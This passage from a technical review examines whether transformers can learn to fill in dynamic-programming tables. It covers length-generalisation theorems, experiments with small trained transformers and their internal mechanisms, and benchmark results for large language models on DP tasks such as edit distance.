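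The learning theorems above cover only test problems like those in the training data, so they do not show that a model can fill in a larger table. Two results on length generalisation appear to contradict each other. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers with chain of thought can learn to do anything a Turing machine can do, in a way that generalises across lengths. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) proves that under standard conditions such transformers can learn with length generalisation only for problems in TC0, the class a single pass is already limited to.

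Both papers use C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs can count how many earlier tokens meet a condition and compare the counts. Huang and colleagues had shown that if a C-RASP program solves a task, an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs once its training inputs are long enough. This learner picks a simple transformer that fits all the training data up to a given length. The guarantee is therefore about what the data and a preference for simplicity can determine, and it does not cover training by gradient descent.

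Jiang and colleagues simulate a counter machine, which has a finite set of states and several counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. To test whether a string contains an even number of a's, the machine repeatedly subtracts 2 from the number of a's. Each subtraction adds one token to the chain, so the current value is the number of a's minus twice the number of these tokens. The machine accepts "aaaa", for which the values are 4, 2 and 0, and rejects "aaa", for which they are 3, 1 and −1.

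Counter machines can compute anything, but in this simulation they receive only a count of each letter. That is enough if the order of the letters does not matter, or if the input uses only one letter. For other inputs, Jiang and colleagues add a positional encoding based on the binary digits of each position number. The model writes dummy tokens until it reaches a position whose digits match the places where a particular letter occurs, then repeats this for the next letter. An input of 20 letters needs about two million dummy tokens before the computation starts.

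Kraus and colleagues assume a fixed vocabulary and standard positional encodings. The chain can then use the input only through a fixed number of counts and the last few letters. Each count has about log n bits, so there are polynomially many combinations. A TC0 circuit can calculate the counts and look up the chain's final answer, however long the chain is.

The two results are consistent because Jiang and colleagues' special encoding is not one of the standard ones. Their result for inputs over a one-letter alphabet needs no such encoding, but it is also consistent with the limit. Only one such input exists at each length, so a family of circuits can have the right answer for each length built in, even if no program could calculate it.

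Kraus and colleagues then show that a larger vocabulary removes the limit. Each cell of the Turing machine's tape gets its own "signpost" token, and the number of these tokens grows with the input. The chain also records changes to cells instead of their values. C-RASP cannot directly find the latest entry for a cell, but it can work out the current value by counting changes. If the log for a cell reads 0→1, 1→0, 0→1, there are two changes to 1 and one change away from it, so the cell now holds a 1.

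| Result | Inputs | Positional encoding | Vocabulary | What can generalise across lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | order of letters irrelevant | none | fixed | anything computable |
| Jiang and colleagues | any | special | fixed | anything computable, with exponentially long chains |
| Kraus and colleagues | any | standard | fixed | only problems in TC0 |
| Kraus and colleagues | any, with signposts | standard | growing | anything computable, with about one block of tokens per machine step |

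For DP, the limit means that a transformer may be able to express a chain that still does not generalise. If TC0 and NC1 differ, this is true of the hard grammars in Feng and colleagues' impossibility theorem when the vocabulary is fixed. For edit distance, the limit rules nothing out unless someone proves that the problem lies outside TC0. A DP chain names its cells and writes each one only once, so it does not need a log of changes. But with a fixed vocabulary, the names have to be spelled out in digits, and these do not count as signposts.

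The limit also implies only that generalisation fails for some increase in length, so a model may still succeed on inputs twice as long. In practice, context windows are limited, so a finite set of signposts can cover them. Training can start the numbering at a random signpost so that all of them appear even when inputs are short. Kraus and colleagues found that signposts and logs of changes improved length generalisation in small trained models.

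Huang and colleagues prove that transformers trained with actual gradient descent can learn to track shuffles of objects and generalise to longer sequences. The running result of the shuffles is a DP table with a single row, so this task is closer to DP than graph search is. The proof also needs a vocabulary that grows with the input, so that every step has its own name.

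## Experiments that train small transformers

The theorems about gradient descent cover graph search and the tracking of shuffles only under special conditions. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training produces a network that fills in a DP table. Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on four tasks to complement their proofs. Later researchers tested how far such models generalise and what they compute internally.

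### Four tasks, with and without a chain of thought

The four tasks are the two mathematical ones and the two DP problems from the theory, each at three sizes:

| Task | Sizes | What the chain contains |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic modulo 11 | 4, 5 or 6 operators | the expression, rewritten after each operation |
| Linear equations modulo 11 | 3, 4 or 5 variables | the system, rewritten after eliminating each variable |
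| Longest increasing subsequence | 50, 80 or 100 numbers | one stored answer for each number |
| Edit distance | strings averaging 12, 16 or 20 letters | the costs in the table |

For each dataset, Feng and colleagues generated a million training problems and 100,000 test problems, with no overlap between the two. Both sets came from the same generator. For edit distance, it made the second string random 40% of the time and otherwise an edited copy of the first, so that the data included both large and small distances.

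All the models had a width of 256, four attention heads per layer and GeLU activation. Those that generated a chain of thought had three layers, and those that answered directly had three, four or five. Each was trained for 100 passes over the data. In the tests, the chain-of-thought models generated their own chains, always choosing the most likely token, and only the final answer was scored.

The three-layer models with a chain of thought were nearly perfect on every task at every size. The models that answered directly mostly scored below 60% and did especially poorly on linear equations. Extra layers usually helped them, but their accuracy dropped sharply as the inputs grew. For five equations in five variables, a correct chain has roughly 500 tokens, so the models with a chain of thought must have made very few mistakes per token.

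The comparison is a little uneven because a chain gives a model many more tokens to learn from than an answer alone does. When Li, Liu and colleagues controlled for this, models with a chain still did better, so having more tokens to learn from doesn't fully explain their advantage.

### Where the experiments depart from the theorem

For the longest increasing subsequence, Feng and colleagues trained on the one-index table, which has much shorter chains than the two-index version but violates the theorem's assumption about the transition function. The models still learned it easily. The assumption is sufficient for the proof, but training can succeed without it, at least for lists of this size.

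The trained models' chains also differ from those in the proof. They consist of ordinary tokens instead of vectors, and they list the stored answers without the cell indices. The construction finds a cell such as (1, 0) by searching for its index, which these chains don't contain, so the model has to infer each token's cell from its position. Success on these tasks therefore shows that the models learned some way to fill in the table, but not that they learned the construction.

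Finally, the training data supplied every step, so the models had to learn a transition function from millions of worked cells but did not have to discover the DP algorithm. Feng and colleagues leave open how a model could learn from only a few demonstrations, or from answers alone.

### Training on damaged chains

Real training text contains gaps and mistakes, so Feng and colleagues also damaged the chains for arithmetic with ten operators. At a damage rate of 10%, they left out 10% of the intermediate steps and replaced one random token in 10% of the remaining steps.

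| Damage rate | Steps left intact | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100.0% |
| 10% | 81% | 98.5% |
| 20% | 64% | 97.6% |
| 30% | 49% | 95.8% |

The middle column follows from that definition, which comes from the paper's appendix and implies that only about one chain in a thousand would be completely intact at the highest rate. The main text instead describes the same test as damaging 30% of the data, which could mean that most chains were intact. In that case, the result would be less surprising.

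Random damage is also fairly easy to ignore. The wrong tokens differ from one example to the next, so the correct token remains the most likely, and the models always output the most likely token. A consistent mistake, such as a wrong cost for replacing a letter, would be much harder to distinguish from the rule.

### Longer inputs than in training

Feng and colleagues tested inputs longer than those seen in training only on arithmetic. They trained a three-layer model on expressions with 1 to 15 operators and tested it on expressions with 16, 17 and 18. The model still performed well, which they take as a sign that it had learned the solution "to some extent". For this test they switched to relative position encodings, which represent the distance between two tokens instead of each token's absolute position.

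A later study extended the test to DP tables. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Auto-regressive Chain-of-Thought through Loop-Aligned Reasoning*, trained models of the same size on three of the four tasks, using another encoding that depends on relative distance:

| Task | Training range | Test range |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | up to 15 operators | 15 to 25 |
| Edit distance | up to 30 letters | 30 to 40 |
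| Longest increasing subsequence | up to 100 numbers | 100 to 120 |

The models with a chain of thought had perfect accuracy within the training range, but their accuracy fell sharply beyond it on all three tasks. This need not contradict the earlier result for arithmetic, because that test added only three operators, which is much easier than adding ten.

Yu and colleagues checked the models' chains for the longest increasing subsequence problem token by token on lists of 105 numbers. The first few answers were mostly right, but accuracy declined steadily after that. The separators between groups of answers stayed correct, so the models had learned the format of the table better than its contents. Lists of 101 numbers gave similar results. One extra number can add a whole group to the chain, because the chain writes its answers in groups of ten and fills up the last group. A list of 101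 numbers therefore needs eleven groups, and no chain in training had more than ten.

For edit distance, the missing cell indices may be part of the problem. The chain lists the costs row by row, so the cell above the current one is a whole row back. With longer strings, that cell is further back than it usually was in training. A lookup by index, as in the proof, would not depend on this distance.

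Looped transformers did much better on the longer problems in the same study, although the researchers set the number of loops to match each problem's size. Yu and colleagues then trained a looped model to predict one part of the chain at each loop, and used it to write chains for longer problems. After further training on these chains, the ordinary models got more than 90% of tokens right on all three tasks, even at the longest test lengths. By then their training data included problems of those lengths, so the method produces longer training data but doesn't show a model extending the rule by itself.

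The researchers also let the ordinary models write their own longer chains and kept the ones with correct final answers. Training on these chains helped only slightly, because many of them contained wrong steps. Wrong steps like these are also a reason to be cautious about any score that counts only final answers. In edit distance, an error in one cell can disappear if the next cell takes its minimum from a different option.

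### Changing the format of the chain

The theory of length generalisation suggests that the right format could help transformers generalise to longer inputs. Kraus and colleagues tested this by training six-layer transformers with 25 million parameters on inputs of length up to 30 and evaluating them on inputs of length up to 60.

On parity, models trained with a standard chain of thought failed on inputs longer than those in training. In the format that worked, the model writes E (even) and O (odd) in turn, starting with E, and stops when it has written one more token than there are 1s in the input. For 1101 the chain is E O E O, and the last token gives the answer, odd. The model only has to compare two counts, so it doesn't need to find its place in the input. Models trained with this format generalised robustly to twice the training length.

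The other two tasks were evaluating Boolean formulas and tracking shuffles of five objects. Signposts, which give each place in the input its own token, clearly improved length generalisation on both. On shuffles, models with signposts handled inputs about 1.7 times as long as those in training, and also recording changes improved the results further. These results come from the three training runs for each format that did best on a validation set that included longer inputs, so a typical run would probably do worse.

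Another option is to keep the input to each step short. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes a transformer that executes small programs line by line. Its test programs run for up to 7,552 lines, about 60 times the limit in training. A method called PENCIL keeps the text the model reads at each step within 4,096 tokens, however long the program runs. This kind of test therefore measures whether a model can keep applying a rule, but not whether it can find an entry in a chain that keeps growing.

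### The iteration head

Test scores do not show how a model fills in a table, so Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, examined the internal computations of two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer. They trained these on tasks in which each step combines the previous result with the next input symbol, which amounts to filling in a DP table with a single row. The tasks were copying bits, parity, and the rule "multiply the previous result by the next number and add 1, modulo 11".

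They first worked out by hand how such a network could do this. Suppose the input is 1 0 1 1, followed by an end marker at position 5, and the model has written the first two running parities, 1 and 1, at positions 6 and 7. To write the third:

1. The first head finds the end marker and fetches its position, 5.
2. The first MLP helps to work out which input symbol comes next: 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
3. The second head fetches the symbol at position 3, which is 1.
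4. The second MLP combines this with the previous parity, 1, and the result is 0.

Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head. The trained models' attention followed the pattern closely and barely changed with the contents of the input. To check that the pattern mattered, the researchers forced the attention to match it exactly, and accuracy stayed perfect. When they removed the focus of either head, accuracy fell almost to chance.

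The lookup and the transition function were also largely separate. The researchers retrained only the second MLP of a model that had learned to copy bits, and the model reached 100% accuracy on parity within 20 passes over the data. In another experiment, models that first learned the multiplication rule needed fewer than 300 passes in total to learn parity, compared with about 1,000 for models trained on parity alone.

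The iteration head works much like the part of the DP construction that finds the letters the next cell needs. Amiri and colleagues note that the DP construction essentially uses only hard attention, and that the iteration head also amounts to hard attention on one position at a time. But in a single-row table, the previous answer is already at the current position, so the iteration head never has to find an older answer. Finding older answers is the harder part of filling in an edit-distance table.

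Even on these simple tasks, some models learned other methods. In narrow networks, the first layer sometimes merged neighbouring input symbols so that the second head only had to find every other position. One-layer transformers also learned to write correct chains for parity, although an iteration head needs two layers. At a width of 32, models that answered parity directly did better than models that wrote a chain on inputs of up to 32 bits. The researchers attribute this to narrow networks having more difficulty subtracting positions than adding up a few bits.

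Studies of related tasks also found more than one kind of mechanism. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) finds that, in a looped transformer that does modular addition, the first attention layer copies the variables it needs from fixed relative positions. *Spectral Journey* (2025) reports that a transformer trained to find shortest paths learned a method that relies on distances between the vectors that represent parts of the graph, rather than on a step-by-step search.

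### When models learn a different rule

A model can also apply the wrong rule and still get most steps right. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences in which each number is a fixed combination of the previous few, modulo 127. These are single-row DP tables too, but here the network has to use several earlier answers.

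In the sequence 1, 2, 3, 6, 11, 20, 37, each number from the fourth on is the sum of the previous three. From the fifth on, each number is also twice the previous one minus the number four places back. For the last number, 20 + 11 + 6 and 2 × 20 − 3 both give 37. Chen and colleagues call the second rule a shortcut because it uses two numbers instead of three. However, it reaches one place further back, so it cannot predict the fourth number. They define a shortcut's delay as the number of early predictions it misses, which is 1 here.

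In two-layer models trained on rules with three terms, the delay largely determined what the models learned:

| Delay of the shortcut | What the models learned |
|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | the shortcut easily, the stated rule only with difficulty |
| 5 or 7 | the shortcut first, the stated rule later |
| 9 or 13 | the stated rule, with no shortcut phase |

Training minimises the total error over the sequence. A shortcut with a delay of 1 is wrong only at the first prediction, so little error remains to push the model towards the stated rule. When the researchers gave the first prediction 40 times its normal weight, models learned the stated rule even where a short-delay shortcut was available. However, they learned more slowly at later positions, where the shortcut would have been easier.

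Both rules give the same answers on ordinary test sequences, so to find out which rule a model uses, Chen and colleagues fed the models random numbers that follow no rule. After 5, 9, 1, 4, for example, the stated rule gives 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, but the shortcut gives 2 × 4 − 5 = 3. They then searched for the formula that best matched the model's outputs. One model with a delay of 1 used the stated rule at the earliest positions and then switched to the shortcut. A model with a delay of 9 made the same switch later in the sequence, so the boundary between the last two rows of the table is not sharp.

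In these experiments, the models received the true earlier numbers at every step. A model that writes its own chain has to produce the fourth number, and the shortcut doesn't work at that step. A mistake there would carry over into the numbers that follow, so a model could score well on individual predictions and still write bad chains.

Shortcuts are not always harmful. The researchers also hid some of the numbers from models that were learning the rule "add the previous two". If the last number is missing, the next one can still be calculated by doubling the number before the missing one and adding the number before that. The models learned such formulas for different patterns of missing numbers, and in three examples the formulas matched 90% to 98.8% of the models' outputs on random numbers.

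When no numbers were missing, models trained on two-term rules did apply the rule to the most recent numbers. In one test, the models had to infer which of two rules a sequence followed. They continued it correctly at least 98% of the time, even after the researchers replaced the early part with random numbers. Their attention heads still gave some weight to this early part, which the predictions did not need. An attention map alone is therefore weak evidence of what a model computes, and the interventions on the iteration head are more convincing than its attention maps.

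Rules with four terms were much harder to learn, and the models generalised only when a two-term shortcut existed. On other rules, some models fitted the training data but failed on new sequences, and some could not fit the training data. The DP theorem covers all these rules, because each number depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. Training therefore failed to find solutions that a transformer can express.

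### Which theories predict what training finds

Each step of a chain is a single pass through the network, so it matters which tasks a transformer can learn to do in one pass. Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven theories with training results. In the first experiment, they trained and tested four-layer models on inputs of the same size, up to 256. In the second, they trained models on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They counted a task as easy if at least one training run reached 90% accuracy, adjusted for guessing.

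The table shows how many of each theory's predictions were right:

| Theory | How it models a transformer | Same size | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | hard attention with a causal mask | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 |
| AC0 | constant-depth circuits without majority gates | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| TC0 | constant-depth threshold circuits | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| C-RASP | programs that count earlier tokens | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 |
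| MPC | many computers that exchange short messages | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| BAPO | limited information from earlier to later text | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | hard to learn if changing any of many bits changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |

Eleven of the 19 tasks in the first experiment and ten of the 16 in the second turned out to be hard. In both experiments, predicting "hard" for every task would have been correct more often than the predictions based on TC0 or MPC. The TC0 limit is useful for impossibility proofs, but it is a poor predictor of what training will achieve.

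C-RASP did best, but it lacks the operation that the DP construction relies on most, looking up an entry by its content. It therefore predicts that transformers should struggle with one-hop induction, the task of finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and returning the token that came after it. The trained models learned this task, and in 5 of the 27 combinations of model size and position encoding they also solved it on inputs up to eight times as long as the training inputs.

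More complicated lookups were much harder to learn. The models learned to fetch one item by its position in lists of every size. When they had to fetch two or three items and check whether all, or any, of them were 1, they succeeded only on short lists, with a maximum length between 16 and 64 items. They failed to learn the parity of two or three fetched bits. They learned to do two lookups in a row, where the first result determines where to look next, only for inputs of size 8, and they never learned to do three in a row. Filling in a DP cell similarly combines several lookups, and the knapsack problem also needs two in a row.

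Length generalisation also depended heavily on the position encoding, and no encoding worked for every task. For example, relative encodings worked for one-hop induction but failed for checking brackets nested to any depth. Only a model with no position encoding succeeded at that task, and only in one of its five training runs. None of the seven theories explains these differences.

One of the tasks that the models failed to learn was to say whether a given link appears in a graph. When Altabaa and colleagues trained the network to give an answer for every link instead of only a final answer, it learned the task. The chains in the DP experiments provide similarly detailed training targets, because the model must learn to predict every cell of the table. This may be one reason small transformers learn to fill in DP tables even though they struggle with simpler-looking lookups.

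## Tests of large language models on dynamic-programming tasks

The small transformers in those experiments each learned one task from many worked examples. A general-purpose language model usually gets only a description of the problem, so it has to choose a method and carry it out. Tests of such models therefore measure several abilities at once, and a low score can have several causes.

### An early test on short lists

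Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, gave GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 three multi-step tasks, including a textbook dynamic-programming problem. In that problem, the model receives a list of integers between −5 and 5 and has to choose numbers with the largest possible sum without choosing two adjacent numbers.

Let a(i) be the i-th number and dp(i) the best sum available from position i to the end of the list. Then

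dp(i) = max( dp(i+1), a(i) + dp(i+2), 0 ),

where any dp beyond the end of the list counts as 0. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, working from right to left gives 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8. A second pass from left to right recovers the choice, which is 3 and 5.

Dziri and colleagues represent each solution as a computation graph, much as Xu and Sato do. They write out the graph's values in order as a chain of thought, which they call a scratchpad.

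When the models had no examples to follow, their accuracy fell to near zero as the lists grew. Worked scratchpads in the prompt helped GPT-4 at most lengths, but accuracy still declined on longer lists. These tests took place between January and May 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 142,000 lists, or 80% of all possible lists of up to five numbers. With or without scratchpads, the model was nearly perfect on new lists of these lengths but failed on lists of six to ten numbers.

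Some details of the set-up made longer lists especially hard. A scratchpad for five numbers labels its cells from 0 to 4, but one for ten numbers starts with cell 9, a label that never appeared in training. Random starting points, which Kraus and colleagues used for their signposts, remedy this problem. Dziri and colleagues also sampled tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one, which adds mistakes to long chains. Their published sample scratchpad contains the false statement "7 != 2 + 5". If their template produced such statements throughout, the training data contained wrong arithmetic.

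### The claim about matching fragments

Dziri and colleagues conclude that transformers solve such tasks largely by matching fragments of solutions from their training data, without necessarily learning the general rule. They found that the computations behind each value had appeared more often in the training data when the model's final answer was correct.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because, by the paper's definition, the researchers looked up the computations that the model wrote, including its mistakes. A wrong value, and any later value that depends on it, will rarely match training data made from correct solutions. Wrong answers would therefore have fewer matches even if the model had learned the rule and made only occasional mistakes in applying it.

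The paper has better evidence that models can predict parts of the answer. In a list of ten numbers, knowing the first three removes 97% of the uncertainty about whether to choose the first. In the middle of the list, knowing a number and its two neighbours removes nearly 80% of the uncertainty about whether to choose that number. A model can therefore get much of the output right without filling in a table.

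### Why these failures do not contradict the constructions

Each cell in this task depends on one input number and two earlier answers, so the task meets the conditions of the DP theorem. Dziri and colleagues note that transformers can express all their tasks. But the theorem does not guarantee that GPT-3 will learn suitable weights from lists of up to five numbers.

In theory, the task doesn't even need a chain of thought. Let d(i) = dp(i) − dp(i+1). Then

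d(i) = max( 0, a(i) − d(i+1) ),

which is always a whole number from 0 to 5, so an automaton with six states can do the calculation. Each step reverses the order of the states and may merge some of them. Repeating such steps cannot produce the complicated shuffles that Barrington's theorem requires, so a constant-depth threshold circuit can solve the task. The impossibility theorems therefore do not explain why the models failed to answer directly.

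*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) shows how far training can fall short of what a network can express. Across three tasks, models with the recurrence built in by hand were exact in all seven cases checked. When models had to learn part of the recurrence from a random start, they reached 45.95% on finding the maximum subarray, 97.85% on the longest common subsequence and 74.61% on the optimal binary search tree. A model's failure on a task therefore does not show that no weights would succeed.

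### When a chain of thought helps

Kurtulush tested whether chain of thought helps more on problems that need more serial steps. The three models were ordinary instruction-following models, not reasoning models, which learn to write a long chain of thought before they answer. For direct answers, Kurtulush limited the output to 32 tokens on most benchmarks, compared with 2,048 for a chain of thought. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first without and then with a chain of thought:

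| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

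Kurtulush estimated serial depth by counting calculation steps in GSM8K and equations in MATH. Without a chain of thought, the largest model scored 54% on GSM8K problems with one step, 18% on those with four to six steps, and 7% on those with seven or more, although the last group contained only 14 problems. With a chain of thought, it scored above 91% in every group. Chain of thought helped about as much when the problems had new names and numbers, so memorised answers do not explain the benefit.

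This pattern should appear if the chain supplies missing serial steps. But a chain also gives the model more total computation, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

For HumanEval, Kurtulush measured depth by how deeply the program's code is nested. The resulting breakdown is unreliable because the original scoring program failed to remove formatting markers, which made working code crash. Its scores for direct answers average 15.9%, which Kurtulush corrects elsewhere in the paper to 62.2%.

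Chain of thought significantly lowered accuracy only for Qwen-2.5-7B on HumanEval, from 74.4% to 45.7%. Kurtulush has no explanation for this. Direct answers on HumanEval could be up to 256 tokens long, so the test compares writing a program immediately with explaining it first.

An earlier draft also reported large losses on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but these came from another scoring error. The scoring program took the first standalone capital letter from A to D as the answer, and this was usually A when the model went through the options in turn.

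### Long procedures in reasoning models

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how long models can follow a simple procedure. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each word a number between −99 and 99. The model then receives a series of words and must add up their numbers. This amounts to a DP table with a single row, in which each running total depends on the previous total and one lookup.

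In one version, each model received one word at a time and had to write the new total immediately. Nearly all were almost perfect on the first word. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of the sequences by the 15th word.

When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation, models without a thinking phase also became less accurate on later words, even though the scoring accounted for the wrong starting total. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not have this problem.

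In another version, the model received all the words at once. Without a chain of thought, no model could reliably handle more than six words. The table shows the longest lists that four reasoning models could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The last two columns are calculated from these lengths, assuming that errors are independent and models never correct them.

| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate | Chance of 441 correct steps |
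|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 | 80% |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 | 44% |

The 441 steps match the number of cells in the earlier 20-letter edit-distance example, but each inner cell there needs up to five lookups, so these percentages are probably too high for that task. However, these were the leading models of September 2025, and newer ones may do much better. Sinha and colleagues say their results describe the models they tested, not inherent limits of transformers. Theory does not rule out a direct answer on this task either, since a shallow threshold circuit can do the addition.

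*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on computing the edit distance between two short strings. With four examples in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B got 89.0% right, and the others scored between 0% and 43%. Some of these weaker models were larger than GPT-OSS-20B, so size alone does not explain the difference.

Part of the difficulty may come from tokenization, before the DP begins. The models' tokens averaged about three letters in English words, so a model needed each token's spelling before it could compare letters. The constructions avoid this step because they receive each letter as a separate token.

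In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight reasoning models 12 tasks, including knapsack, coin change, and the longest increasing and longest common subsequences. The inputs had 10 to 100 items, and the models could not use code or other tools. The number of tokens they wrote was only loosely related to the running time of the standard algorithms. For example, one 253-billion-parameter model needed more tokens to sort 80 numbers with 50% accuracy than to solve subset-sum problems of the same size, although sorting is much easier for a computer. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models often solve subset-sum problems by local reasoning.

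### Four causes of failure

A model can fail on a DP problem because it uses the wrong recurrence, miscalculates a cell, loses a reference to an earlier cell, or runs out of output length. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the correct table from right to left is 2, 5, 5, 7, 8. Each cause would change it differently:

| Cause | Example | Resulting table |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recurrence | allowing neighbours, with a(i) + dp(i+1) | 2, 7, 8, 10, 13 |
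| Wrong cell | max(5, 2 + 5) = 6 | 2, 5, 5, 6, 8 |
| Lost reference | fetching 2 instead of 5, so max(5, 2 + 2) = 5 | 2, 5, 5, 5, 8 |
| Output too short | stopping after three cells | 2, 5, 5 |

The final sum is still 8 despite the wrong cell and the lost reference, so a test that scores only final answers, like that of Larni and colleagues, would miss both errors. Even when the final answer is wrong, such a test cannot identify the cause.

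Checking every cell gives more information. Dziri and colleagues separated new errors from those that followed correctly from an earlier mistake, and found that inherited errors were usually more common. They did not count wrong lookups separately, but this would be possible because their scratchpads include the numbers used to compute each cell. Other traces contain too little detail. For ordering matrix multiplications, *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) records the best places to split the sequence but not their costs, so a wrong split could come from a wrong cost or a wrong comparison.

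Sinha and colleagues gave the models the recurrence, which rules out a wrong recurrence as the cause of errors. They also tested lookups and additions separately, and the models did much better on each alone than on the two combined.

*Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) replays the chains of thought from 24,000 attempts at search problems, by models trained for the task, step by step to find the first mistake. The models almost never chose the wrong place to continue the search. In about two thirds of the first errors, they applied the rule correctly but misjudged whether the result had already appeared in the chain. This resembles failing to look up an earlier entry in a DP table.

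Wu and colleagues tested whether output length was limiting accuracy by cutting each chain of thought at limits from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens and asking for an answer from what the model had written so far. If accuracy is still rising at the highest limit, more tokens would probably help. A complete table for two 100-letter strings has 10,201 cells, so 16,000 tokens would allow fewer than two tokens per cell.

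Critics also cited output length in a dispute about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes at least 2^N − 1 moves with N disks. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed as such puzzles grew, and critics blamed the length of the solutions. But the models also failed on other puzzles that needed only 11 or 24 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens for up to eight disks and found that this token limit was not the main cause of failure. Short puzzles can still require difficult planning, so these results do not show that the models miscalculated individual steps.

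### Correct answers from incorrect steps

A correct answer does not show that the written steps produced it. Dziri and colleagues often found correct values on their DP task that did not follow from the model's written calculations. When models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after at least one error in the steps. The researchers suggest that the models had memorised some of the answers.

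Even a chain with no errors would not show that the model used the written steps to reach its answer, because it might have found the answer another way and written the steps alongside it. To find out, researchers have to change the steps or the network's internal computations and see whether the answer changes, as Cabannes and colleagues did with the iteration head. Outside researchers often cannot do this with commercial models, and Wu and colleagues note that most of these models show only part or a summary of their reasoning.

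### Writing a program instead of filling in the table

A model can also solve a DP problem by writing a program for a computer to run. It needs the right recurrence and working code, but does not have to calculate or look up any cells itself. The program stays the same length however large the table is. In a preliminary test, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They usually succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although the solution has 32,767 moves.

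Finding the recurrence can still be difficult. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026), GPT-4o wrote DP programs that passed all the tests for 60% of the easy problems, 47% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 87%, 73% and 20%. Neither model is among the strongest current ones.

A program can fail because of a coding error rather than a wrong recurrence. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) distinguishes these causes by having people judge the algorithm before the computer runs the code. On one problem about a tree, GPT-5 kept a count from the root to each node but not from the node to the leaves. Its states lacked information that the answer depended on, so even a correctly filled table would have given the wrong answer.
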